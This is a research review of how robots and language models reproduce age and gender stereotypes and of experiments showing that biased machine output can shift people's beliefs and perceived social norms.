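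Researchers have studied elderspeak mostly in people. The closest test of language models is a student poster on models' health advice by Phan, Campos and colleagues, *An Age-Sensitive Benchmark for Safety Disparities and Representational Bias*. It reports shifts in tone that include simpler language, which is a feature of elderspeak, but also greater formality, so the models seem not to have used elderspeak's pet names.

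### Adapting to a need or to a stereotype

Many older people want a machine to adapt to them. In *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026), Tuttösí, Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues describe taking a robot called Mirokaï to an American care home, where almost all the residents said it talked too fast. The team slowed its speech to 80% of the original speed. Twenty-seven residents, with an average age of 83.5, then took part in conversations, quizzes and exercises, and far fewer had trouble understanding it. Some still found it too fast, and others found the voice too high-pitched.

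The team concluded that residents needed to control the voice themselves, and added spoken commands for slower, faster, louder and softer. It also stopped slowing every word equally. In earlier research with second-language listeners, uniform slowing had sometimes caused negative attitudes, while slowing only selected words and sounds kept the voice respectful. On a later visit to a home for adults with disabilities, the team saw no one have trouble understanding the robot. These are informal observations of different groups, and several team members work for the robot's manufacturer. Still, the changes began with residents' complaints rather than a theory about old people.

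The same robot needed slower speech at Lyon airport, where the difficulty was noise. Slow speech helps with a problem that can come from a person's hearing, the surroundings or an unfamiliar language, and age is at most a clue to it. This suggests a test for telling the two kinds of adaptation apart. A machine adapts to needs rather than to a stereotype about age if

$$P(T \mid N, A) = P(T \mid N)$$

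where $T$ is the treatment, such as slow speech, $N$ is the person's need, such as how often they ask the robot to repeat itself, and $A$ is their age. In words, two people with the same need get the same treatment, even if one is 30 and the other is 80. A designer could check this with pairs of users who hear equally well but differ in age. The test works for physical help too. A robot should offer to carry a tray because the person is struggling with it, not because the person has white hair.

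A machine could pass this test and still be insulting, for instance by calling everyone who is hard of hearing "sweetie", so the change must also help with the person's need. The measure of need must be sound too, because a caregiver's impression that someone is "confused" may already contain the stereotype. García recommends assessing each person's hearing, processing speed and understanding of language, and repeating the assessment as dementia progresses.

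That is feasible in a care home but not in a shop, where a robot may meet a stranger for half a minute. Hearing loss becomes more common with age, so a person's apparent age gives the robot some information about their hearing, and a wrong guess does little harm if the customer can tell it to speed up. But people who look old and hear well will face that wrong guess repeatedly.

Guessing from age may also be unnecessary. Tuttösí and colleagues cite early research in which speech adapted for people with reduced comprehension did not spoil other users' experience. A shop robot could start by speaking at a comfortable pace for everyone and change it on request. Guessing from age is easier to defend when a mistake could injure someone, as when a robot moves more slowly around older adults, which Hurtado and colleagues accept. Even then, a robot that could detect an unsteady walk would not need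 information about age.

### What language models assume about older people

Language models seem to show more benevolent than hostile ageism. Zhang, Ren and Song (2024), in *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are long outdated. The models showed less hostile ageism than human participants but about as much benevolent ageism.

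Researchers disagree about whether models portray older people as less competent. Zhang and colleagues found that their models departed from the usual stereotype of older people as warm but not competent. But in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, GPT-4o described people over 60 as warmer, less competent and more alike than younger people. It often called them generous and wise, but set in their ways.

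In *Double standards of generative AI chatbots*, Belotti and Bozan (2026) interviewed chatbots much as a sociologist interviews people, and found that the chatbots' answers about digital technology avoided sexism but not ageism. In these answers, younger users could expect "tips" and creative uses, while older users could expect "assistance" and health guidance. This might be because the training data is biased or because designers, trainers and users are less sensitive to ageism than to sexism.

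Sojib and colleagues looked for assumptions about age in 594 short stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1. They asked for stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking or making friends, "for" an older adult, a younger adult or a person. When the request gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, and only 6% of protagonists were between 40 and 59.

In about 55% of the stories about older adults, a younger character helped the protagonist, while someone of the same generation helped in only 8%. The help sometimes turned into control. One daughter renovated her father's home for his safety, and an automated refrigerator locked a drawer "for your protection". Other stories praised older characters for learning or changing jobs as though this were surprising at their age.

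However, older protagonists were not clearly less capable. They solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger protagonists, but the difference was not statistically significant. The wording of the request may also have affected the results, because a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader. A care robot that used such a model to plan its work might take over tasks as the fictional daughter did, but a model that writes about an overbearing helper won't necessarily act like one.

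### Age and gender in hiring

Some expectations about age differ for women and men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the American census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Nine language models showed a similar association between gender and age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, roles more strongly linked with men were also more strongly linked with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

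The web misrepresents the workforce, so a model can learn a false belief even from a representative sample of the web. This differs from the case of the robot, which accurately copies biased pedestrians.

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether the association affected ChatGPT's work. In June 2024 they had its GPT-4o mini model write résumés for 54 occupations. Each request included one of 32 names, 16 women's and 16 men's, matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and apparent age. They ran every combination of occupation and name 20 times, producing 34,560 résumés. Compared with men in the same occupation, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

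ChatGPT then scored these résumés, and about 5,000 others without a given name, from 1 to 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, and the highest to older men, but it scored young women above young men.

The writing stage is a clean comparison because the requests differed only in the name. The scores are harder to interpret. ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written, and older applicants would normally have more experience, so it may have rewarded experience rather than age. Experience is a weaker explanation for why age helped men more. Ten extra years raised a man's score by only about 0.4 points more than a woman's, but even that can matter if an employer interviews only the top scorers.

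ChatGPT prefers older applicants, so machines don't always favour the young. *BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of the ten models it tested leaned towards older workers overall. It asked each model whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then asked the reverse. All ten rejected the claim in favour of younger workers, and they tended to agree, though less strongly, with the claim in favour of older ones.

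The stereotype of the outdated older worker can reappear when a question is less direct. Blackham (2026), in *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, told ChatGPT that a technology employer wanted "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asked which age group to hire. It suggested people aged 21 to 30 and 30 to 45. Some months later it answered "30s–50s". Two answers to a question that asks for an age group are weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. But ChatGPT also offered to draft an advertisement, and the draft used phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective". These could put off older applicants without mentioning age, and asking models for their opinion of older workers would not reveal them.

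Models' replies can also be condescending to the young. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), when a model played an old person replying to a young one, its replies included words such as "honey", "kid" and "my dear". These examples came from the three scenarios in which information about the speakers changed the replies most, so they are extreme cases. An assistant that addressed young managers this way would reinforce doubts about their authority only if the people who heard it took the tone seriously.

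### Effects on people's beliefs

Sojib and colleagues point out that research on fairness in AI covers age far less than gender or race. Most of the work on age examines what machines produce, and few studies have tested how that output affects people's beliefs.

Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with Google Images instead of a robot or chatbot. They randomly assigned 459 Americans to search for pictures of occupations or, as a control, of unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Participants' estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's after they chose a picture of a woman, and 0.64 years higher after they chose one of a man. The control group's estimates were already 2.15 years lower for jobs they associated with women, and this gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who had searched for pictures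 of the jobs.

The participants chose their own pictures, so who saw a woman and who saw a man was not random. People who already imagined a young woman in a job may have picked a picture to match. Participants also gave their estimates immediately afterwards, so the shift may not have lasted.

Research hints at both harmful and helpful effects from AI. Sojib and colleagues cite research by Chen and others in which ageist statements may have influenced people more when attributed to AI. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors* that the image of an AI doctor can help patients judge medical expertise without being swayed by age stereotypes. Neither finding shows whether care home staff will start calling residents "sweetie" after months of working beside a robot that does.

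## Does dealing with a biased machine change what people expect of one another?

Few researchers have tested whether dealing with a biased robot changes how people see one another. Larger experiments exist for image search, image generators and decision aids, although some concern judgments unrelated to social groups.

### A robot that moderated debates

The most direct test is a study of human-robot interaction (HRI), *Implications of AI Bias in HRI* (Hitron, Morag Yaar and Erel, 2023). In it, 33 pairs of students, each a man and a woman, debated the regulation of television content, which the researchers chose because it has little to do with gender. A simple robot without a human shape sat on the table between them, and each debater could speak only when it turned towards them. A researcher told them that the robot had learned to moderate from many real debates, but it followed a fixed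 script.

Each debater had four turns, and the researchers randomly assigned the pairs to one of three scripts:

- **Favouring the man:** he got 30 seconds every turn, while the woman's turns shrank from 30 seconds to 15 and then 10. He spoke for 2:00 minutes in total and she spoke for 1:05. The robot then declared him the winner.
- **Favouring the woman:** the robot did the same with the roles reversed.
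- **No preference:** both got 30 seconds every turn, and the robot declared a tie.

The debate lasted about three and a half minutes. The debaters then went to separate rooms, where they took an implicit association test and answered questions about the debate.

An implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words. In this version, names and adjectives appeared one at a time on a screen, and participants sorted them by pressing one of two keys. In the stereotypical round, men's names shared a key with leadership words such as "ambitious", and women's names shared the other key with supportive words such as "helpful". In the counter-stereotypical round, women's names went with leadership and men's names with support. People who associate leadership with men should find the stereotypical round easier and respond faster. The strength of the association is the gap

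$$G = t_{\text{counter}} - t_{\text{stereo}}$$

where $t_{\text{counter}}$ and $t_{\text{stereo}}$ are the average response times in the two rounds. The table gives the times in milliseconds, along with the number of participants who told the interviewer that the man had deserved to win.

| Robot's behaviour | Stereotypical round | Counter-stereotypical round | Gap | Man deserved to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
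| Favoured the man | 976 | 1,147 | 171 | 17 of 22 |
| No preference | 1,026 | 1,100 | 73 | 9 of 22 |
| Favoured the woman | 957 | 926 | −31 | 4 of 22 |

Compared with the neutral robot, the robot that favoured men widened the gap by about 98 milliseconds, and the one that favoured women narrowed it by about 104. Both differences are close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04 and p = 0.05), so replacing a few participants could have changed the conclusion.

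Only 4 of the 44 participants who had met a biased robot attributed its conduct to bias, and none of the other 22 participants did. All four had met the robot that favoured women, and three of them were men. About two-thirds of the people who had met a biased robot called it fair or objective. Some explained its decision by a debater's confident voice or better arguments. People may see no need to explain a result that fits the stereotype, but four people are too few to establish this. Some participants may also have suspected bias but not said so, out of politeness to the interviewer.

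### What the debate experiment leaves open

Psychologists disagree about whether the implicit association test measures what a person believes or only stereotypes they have often come across. Scores can change when the same person retakes the test. *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), which used a similar test, describes the results from that test as only suggestive because they were less stable across two studies than participants' openly stated opinions.

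It is also unclear how well the scores predict behaviour. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people took a version of the test about race and social status, and their scores did not help to predict which job applicants they chose. Earlier research that the paper cites found a link between such scores and discriminatory hiring. A difference of 98 milliseconds is therefore weak evidence that someone would treat a female colleague differently.

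The interviews are easier to interpret, since participants were judging someone they had just met. But the favoured debater had nearly twice as long to make a case, and may have made a better one. Some participants may also have accepted the robot's verdict.

Speaking time also complicates the test scores. People who had just watched a man speak for longer and win had a fresh example of a man leading. A biased human moderator, or even a faulty timer, might have had the same effect. Hitron and colleagues didn't include a human moderator, so their experiment can't show that a biased robot does more harm than a biased person in the same job.

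The sample is also smaller than it looks, because participants debated in pairs. There were only 11 debates for each version of the robot, and one very persuasive speaker could influence two sets of answers. Nobody took the test before the debate, so the comparison depends on random assignment having produced similar groups, which is less reliable with so few debates. Hitron and colleagues acknowledge that the better debaters may have ended up in one group by chance.

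### Cartoon robots and children

Song-Nichols and Young (2020), in *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, measured children's stereotypes before and after they watched a cartoon about robots. Forty-five children aged 6 to 8 answered 36 questions such as "Who should be a florist?", choosing between only men, only women, or both. They then watched the 90-second cartoon, which showed three female robots that would supposedly soon be working in homes and businesses. For 21 children, the robots were a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with hobbies such as baking cookies. For the other 24, they were a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with hobbies such as fixing cars. Both groups then answered the same questions again.

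Both groups of children gave stereotypical answers 46% of the time at first. This rose to 52% in the group that saw stereotypical robots and fell to 41% in the group that saw counter-stereotypical ones, a change of about two answers out of 36 in each case. Practice with the questions can't explain both changes, because they went in opposite directions. The pattern held when Song-Nichols and Young left out the questions about robots, and also when they left out those about the jobs and hobbies in the cartoons. So the children seem to have drawn general conclusions about men and women from three imaginary female robots.

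However, no child met a robot, and Song-Nichols and Young accept that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. The children may also have guessed what the adult wanted to hear, since being asked who should drive trucks both before and after a film about a female truck driver is a fairly strong hint.

The researchers asked who *should* do a job, which comes closer to measuring a norm than a test of reaction times does. But the answers show the children's own opinions, not their normative expectations. A girl might decide that women can be plumbers and still believe that everyone around her disapproves. Neither the cartoon experiment nor the debate experiment measured that belief, so they are evidence about stereotypes, not directly about norms.

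### Pictures of people at work

Image search lets researchers test many more people. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google for pictures of a "person" in the local languages of 37 countries, and later of 52. Searches for countries with more gender inequality tended to return more pictures of men.

They then tested how such results affect people. In one experiment, 130 Americans judged whether a man or a woman was more likely to hold various little-known jobs, such as peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Next they saw what looked like image search results for each job, with either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women, and judged again. Participants named a woman in 58% of cases after the balanced results and in 31% after the male-dominated ones.

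But the male-dominated pictures did not significantly change people's answers, which leaned towards men from the start. The difference arose because the balanced pictures removed this tendency. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the male-dominated pictures maintained the stereotype. To show this, they would have needed to find that the stereotype weakened on its own in a group that saw no pictures.

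In a second experiment, with 137 people, sets of pictures that were 90% men did strengthen the male stereotype, and sets that were 70% women reversed it. The pictures also affected whether participants chose to hire a man or a woman for the job, and a third experiment gave similar results. The conflicting findings on male-dominated pictures may mean that the effect is small, since people who already expect a man have less room to move in that direction than in the other.

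People are probably easier to influence about unfamiliar jobs. Someone who has never heard of a peruker has little evidence except the pictures, and can reasonably rely on them. Most people have met nurses and teachers, so they have other grounds for their beliefs about who does those jobs. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites 2015 research by Kay in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the share of men and women in occupations by about 7%.

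The experiment in *Online images amplify gender bias* also used real occupations, 22 of them from science, technology and the arts. Of its 423 American participants, some searched Google Images for descriptions of the jobs, others searched Google News for text descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated a job with women (−1) or men (+1). The image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of the other two groups, where the maximum strength is 1. The difference was larger for some jobs, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62.

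Searching for text made no significant difference compared with the control group, probably because a written description of a job often doesn't mention gender, while a photograph usually shows it. A chatbot that describes engineers without using "he" or "she" may therefore have less influence than an image generator, which has to show what each engineer looks like.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When it was prompted for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men, though men of all races hold only about 44% of these jobs in the United States. The experiment's 100 participants repeatedly looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial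 manager. Some then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, while the rest viewed abstract patterns. Afterwards everyone repeated the task.

After seeing the generated pictures, people chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. The control group's rate did not change significantly, going from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot also report the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task. Unlike the debate experiment, this one measured each person's judgments before and after, and it used the output of a real AI system. But it measured beliefs about who does the job, not about who ought to do it.

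### Following advice and learning from it

People may also act on a machine's bias without adopting it. Wilson and colleagues had participants choose three of five male applicants to interview for a job. Four were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so participants who passed him over had to pick more people from one group than from the other.

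Without AI advice, participants chose mostly White applicants for high-status jobs 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only White applicants, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White applicants. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on that of real systems, participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they called them poor or unimportant.

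These effects are far bigger than those in the experiments on robots and images, but they were measured while the AI was advising people. Participants made their only unaided choice at the start, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept favouring the same group once the advice stopped. They may have used the AI as a tiebreaker between equally good applicants, without changing their minds about any race. If so, the AI reproduced its bias through their choices without strengthening their own bias, although an applicant who misses an interview is harmed either way.

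To see whether a bias remains, researchers have to take the machine away, as Vicente and Matute (2023) did in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or light cells. An AI assistant advised them correctly on most samples but always wrongly on those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the assistant misjudged 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the researchers removed the assistant, its former users still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the others. They also tended to make the same mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. When Vicente and Matute ran a similar experiment with 197 other people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the assistant was removed.

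In the first of these experiments, 58% of the assistant's users had noticed that it made mistakes, so noticing a machine's errors doesn't reliably protect people from copying them. Warnings help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people copied fewer of an AI's errors when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. But even people who were warned made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

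The medical experiments show that a bias can outlast the advice that caused it, but they used imaginary tissue samples, which people have no opinions about beforehand and don't discuss afterwards. Beliefs about women or older people draw on a lifetime of experience, which could make them harder for a machine to change. It could also make people quicker to accept a machine's bias when it agrees with what they already believe. The experiments don't show which of these would happen with a social stereotype.

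### Do people learn more bias from machines than from one another?

Whether a biased machine makes things worse depends on what would otherwise influence people. The debate experiment did not compare the machine's influence with human influence. Glickman and Sharot did, but with a task about facial expressions. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

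The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these judgments, and it classified pictures as "more sad" 65% of the time. To explain the increase, they trained the same model on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then gave that label every time. If a picture contains no useful clue, the most accurate prediction is always the more common label, so a model can turn a small imbalance in its data into a complete one in its output. This can happen with social stereotypes too. If a model has little information about applicants except gender, and slightly more men than women got the job in the past, its safest prediction is to pick a man every time.

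New participants then judged the faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, the share of "more sad" among their initial judgments rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. They made these judgments before seeing the model's answer, so they had evidently learned the bias rather than merely deferring to the model. Another group saw answers from human participants instead and did not become significantly more biased.

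Part of the reason is that the model's answers were more biased than the human ones. Glickman and Sharot therefore also switched the labels. When people thought that the human answers came from an AI, their own bias did increase, to 55% in the last block. When they thought that the AI's answers came from a human, they learned less of its bias than people who knew the truth. Believing that advice comes from an AI can thus make a bias more persuasive, at least in a task where people expect computers to do well. They may not trust a robot as much to judge who won an argument, though many of the debaters seem to have done so.

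In another of their experiments, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct answer, and another exaggerated the number. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures both had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, which suggests that the same process could spread fair judgments as well as unfair ones. But unlike the dot task, social questions such as who ought to lead a meeting seldom have a correct answer to learn.

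### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people's judgments within minutes, when a vivid example might still have been on their minds, but *Online images amplify gender bias* repeated its implicit association test after three days. Those who had searched for images still associated men with science more strongly than the control group did, while those who had searched for text did not. Aside from the doubts about the test itself, the study had participants do 22 searches in one sitting, which is more concentrated than most people's use of image search.

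Longer use could make the effects bigger or smaller. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people's bias grew with every hundred or so trials, and Vlasceanu and Amodio expect repeated searches to have a cumulative effect. But participants in the faces experiment received no other information about the faces. An office worker whose scheduling assistant always gives men the first slot in a meeting also hears what the women say when their turn comes, and may start to find the assistant irritating. Colleagues may also behave in ways that confirm the machine's bias, which would make it hard to separate their influence from the machine's.

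The Oxford Internet Institute has a research project on how prolonged interaction with AI changes what people expect of other humans. Its description, *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, notes that little is known about this. None of the experiments with debaters, children, image searches or AI advisers followed anyone for more than three days.

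## Can a machine make a contested norm look settled?

A norm can persist even though most people privately reject it, because they think others support it. This is called pluralistic ignorance. How much worse a norm-following machine could make it depends on how badly people already misjudge one another and whether they treat the machine's behavior as evidence of what others think.

### Mistakes about other people's opinions

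Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, asked Princeton students about drinking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can stand in for human participants, reconstructs three of their four studies. In the first study, 132 students rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was, on an 11-point scale. In the second, 242 students also rated their friends. Students typically thought they were less comfortable than their friends and than the average student. They couldn't all be right, because the average student's comfort is the average of what students feel.

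The size of the error depends on the question. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) put the same two questions to new students at Princeton, who rated their own comfort at 6.98 out of 11 and the average student's at 7.76, a modest gap. A 1986 survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice describe, offered five statements to choose from and found a much wider gap. Almost two-thirds of students chose the moderate view that getting drunk now and then is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20% chose one of the two more permissive statements. But more than 60% thought one of those two described the general attitude on campus.

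Mistaken beliefs of this kind can become true. Prentice and Miller's third study followed students over a semester. The men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, but the women's did not.

The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found a similar error about a plainly discriminatory norm. In 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation, as Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recount in *Misperceived Social Norms*. Only a minority favoured strict segregation, but people often estimated that minority at twice its real size or more. Intolerant people overestimated how many others agreed with them, while tolerant people underestimated it, so those with most reason to object felt outnumbered. Laws and institutions also supported segregation, and correcting this error would not have ended it.

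Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how much others accept prejudice "conservative bias", according to *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*. It seems to persist in the United States. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) found that about 82% of Americans agreed with statements in favour of diversity, while people guessed that about 55% would. The error varied little by age, gender, race or region, according to PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion*. Isenberg and Brauer suggest that news coverage may contribute, since the media often report acts of discrimination but rarely report how many people support inclusion. If people judge opinion by what is most visible, a machine that visibly follows a norm could mislead them too.

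### What happened when Saudi men learned the truth

Bursztyn and colleagues studied a case where the error may have kept women out of work. In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. The researchers surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 people from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men were then rewarded for accurately guessing how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

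To check whether the men had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men. When asked directly, 82% said they supported women working. Others received a list of policies and said only how many they supported, so nobody could tell whether women working was one of them. The researchers compared these totals with totals for a list that left out that policy, and estimated support at 80%. Most men therefore seem to have meant what they said. In the same survey, 92% underestimated how many others agreed.

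The researchers told half of the men in Riyadh, chosen at random, the true number in their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men to ask what had happened since. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told some of them that 82% of young married men supported women's work outside the home.

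| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Man signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up for that job | 15% | 26% |

Sign-ups rose only among men who had underestimated support, as one would expect if the correction itself changed their behaviour. Months later, the men who had heard the true figure still believed that more of their neighbours supported women's work. The number of wives with a job outside the home did not rise significantly, though the experiment was too small to detect a moderate increase.

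*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women's employment. But the pattern was markedly different on questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A community can be mistaken about one expectation of women and have a different view, or make a different error, about a related one.

Schroeder and Prentice tested a way to correct students' mistaken beliefs about how comfortable their peers were with drinking. In their first week of classes, groups of new students discussed either the gap between their own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to others, or how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the 66 students from the discussions about comfort who completed a follow-up reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05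 for 77 students from the discussions about responsible decisions. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and fewer than a third of the original 452 students took part in the follow-up.

Surprisingly, the two groups did not differ in how comfortable they thought the average student was. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the discussion had weakened the pressure to conform by showing students that their peers were not unanimous. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity. If they are right, a machine could also do harm by hiding disagreement, even if it doesn't change people's estimates of average opinion.

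### How a norm-following machine could feed the error

Coggins and Steinert argue that a machine may begin by learning the wrong norm. In their example, an organization asks people to help write a robot's norm catalogue. Eighty percent endorse one norm, but many of them are pretending because they think everyone else supports it. A robot that watched these people instead would learn the same norm, since reluctant followers behave much like willing ones.

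What a machine learns about a norm depends on the data its makers collect, as the Saudi figures show. Only 4% of the men in a 2018 national survey had a wife who worked outside the home, so a machine that learned from families' conduct would probably infer that wives should stay at home. In Riyadh, a survey like that of Malle and colleagues, which asked what one is "supposed to do", might well have recorded the men's mistaken beliefs about one another. Asking the men anonymously for their own opinion produced the 87% figure.

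When a machine follows a contested norm, observers may wrongly take its behaviour as evidence that people support the norm. A person who follows the norm despite private doubts might eventually admit them, but a robot has no such doubts to admit. Observers may also infer that somebody chose the machine's behaviour and that the choice reflects what local people want.

Coggins and Steinert add that dissenters may feel more alone and stop looking for allies. Prentice and Miller's fourth study provides some indirect evidence for this. They asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, and those who thought they differed more from their peers felt more alienated from the university, though the difference was imaginary. These students were also less inclined to act on their views. This is only a correlation, and students who already felt alienated may have been quicker to assume that they were unusual.

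People seem to misjudge each other's views much more when they rarely discuss them. Bursztyn and colleagues found only small errors among Saudi men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and very large ones among those who rarely did. An employee who reluctantly follows an unfair custom may admit that reluctance to coworkers over lunch. If a company replaces that employee with a machine, the coworkers lose one chance to discover that they agree.

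### Five robots in an office of 20

A simple calculation shows how large the second of these effects, the false evidence, could be. The figures are an illustration, not data. In an office of 20 people who take turns to chair meetings, 12 always ask a woman to take the minutes and 8 do not. Anyone who judges opinion by conduct will put support for the custom at 12 out of 20, or 60%. The company then adds five robots that chair meetings and follow the custom too. If people count each robot as a fraction $w$ of a person, apparent support becomes

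$$S(w) = \frac{12 + 5w}{20 + 5w}$$

If people ignore the robots, $w$ is 0 and apparent support stays at 60%. It rises to 64% if they count each robot as half a person, and to 68% if they count each as a whole person.

Suppose that only 5 of the 20 employees actually think women should take the minutes, so true support is 25%. Apparent support was then 35 percentage points too high before the robots arrived, and the robots add at most another 8 if $w$ is no more than 1, so most of the error comes from how the staff behave towards one another.

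Eight points can still matter to someone near a threshold. An employee who goes along with a custom only when at least 65% of the office seems to support it would resist at $w = 0.5$ but give in at $w = 1$. Giving in would raise apparent support to 72%, which might persuade a colleague with a threshold of 70%.

The robots have more influence when fewer people follow the norm. In an office of $n$ people, of whom $c$ comply, $m$ compliant robots raise apparent support by

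$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right)\frac{mw}{n + mw}$$

If only 4 of the 20 employees still asked women to take the minutes, five robots with $w = 1$ would raise apparent support from 20% to 36%, twice the increase in the first example. Robots that follow a norm add little to its apparent support when nearly everyone already obeys it, but they could make a declining norm look much more widely supported than it is.

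The formula treats each robot as a separate piece of evidence, which could overstate the robots' effect. Five robots that run the same software reflect one decision by their maker or owner. An employee who realized this might count them as one person, which would make apparent support 13 out of 21, or 62%. On the other hand, $w$ could exceed 1 if staff took the robots' conduct as a sign of what management wants. That belief would be about a few powerful people rather than about colleagues, but it could keep staff quiet just as effectively.

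### How much weight do people give a robot?

Conformity experiments are one way to estimate $w$. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist*, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) adapted Asch's test, in which people judge the length of lines after the rest of a group has given an obviously wrong answer. Adults tended to go along with human peers but resisted a group of small humanoid robots, while children aged 7 to 9 conformed to the robots. In this task, $w$ was close to zero for adults and clearly above zero for children.

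Adults can check the length of a line for themselves, however, but not what their colleagues privately think about who should take the minutes. They may be more willing to rely on a machine when they have so little other evidence. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, adults learned more bias from an AI than from other people, but nobody asked them what other participants believed.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether a robot could affect people's sense of a norm without violating or even discussing it. They were concerned about a flaw in how robots handle ambiguous orders. To save time, a robot that can't tell which object a person means typically asks as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before any other part of its system has checked whether the order is acceptable. If someone tells the robot to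 punch Sean and it knows two people of that name, it may ask which one. The question suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them, even though it might refuse to punch either.

Fifty-eight Americans watched videos online of the robot Pepper in a laboratory. In the first video, participants learned that an experiment was running on one of the computers. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock a computer over, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and whether the robot would think it was permissible. At this point they clearly considered it wrong, giving it an average rating of roughly 2. In a second video, half of the participants saw a man tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The others saw the same scene, except that the man told the robot to inspect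 the computer. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

Participants who had seen the robot ask which computer to knock over became more tolerant of knocking one over. Their ratings rose about one standard deviation more than the other group's, a large effect, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 1.6. They also became more inclined, by a similar amount, to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with it. Jackson and Williams had found the same pattern in earlier experiments in which people only read about such a conversation.

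It is less certain that the robot caused the change. The two videos differed in the man's order as well as the robot's question, so participants may have been influenced by the man, who evidently thought it was fine to knock over a computer. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and add that some participants may have concluded the computers weren't important. A third video, in which the man gave the order and the robot said nothing, would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers measured opinions moments after the video and did not observe anyone's behaviour.

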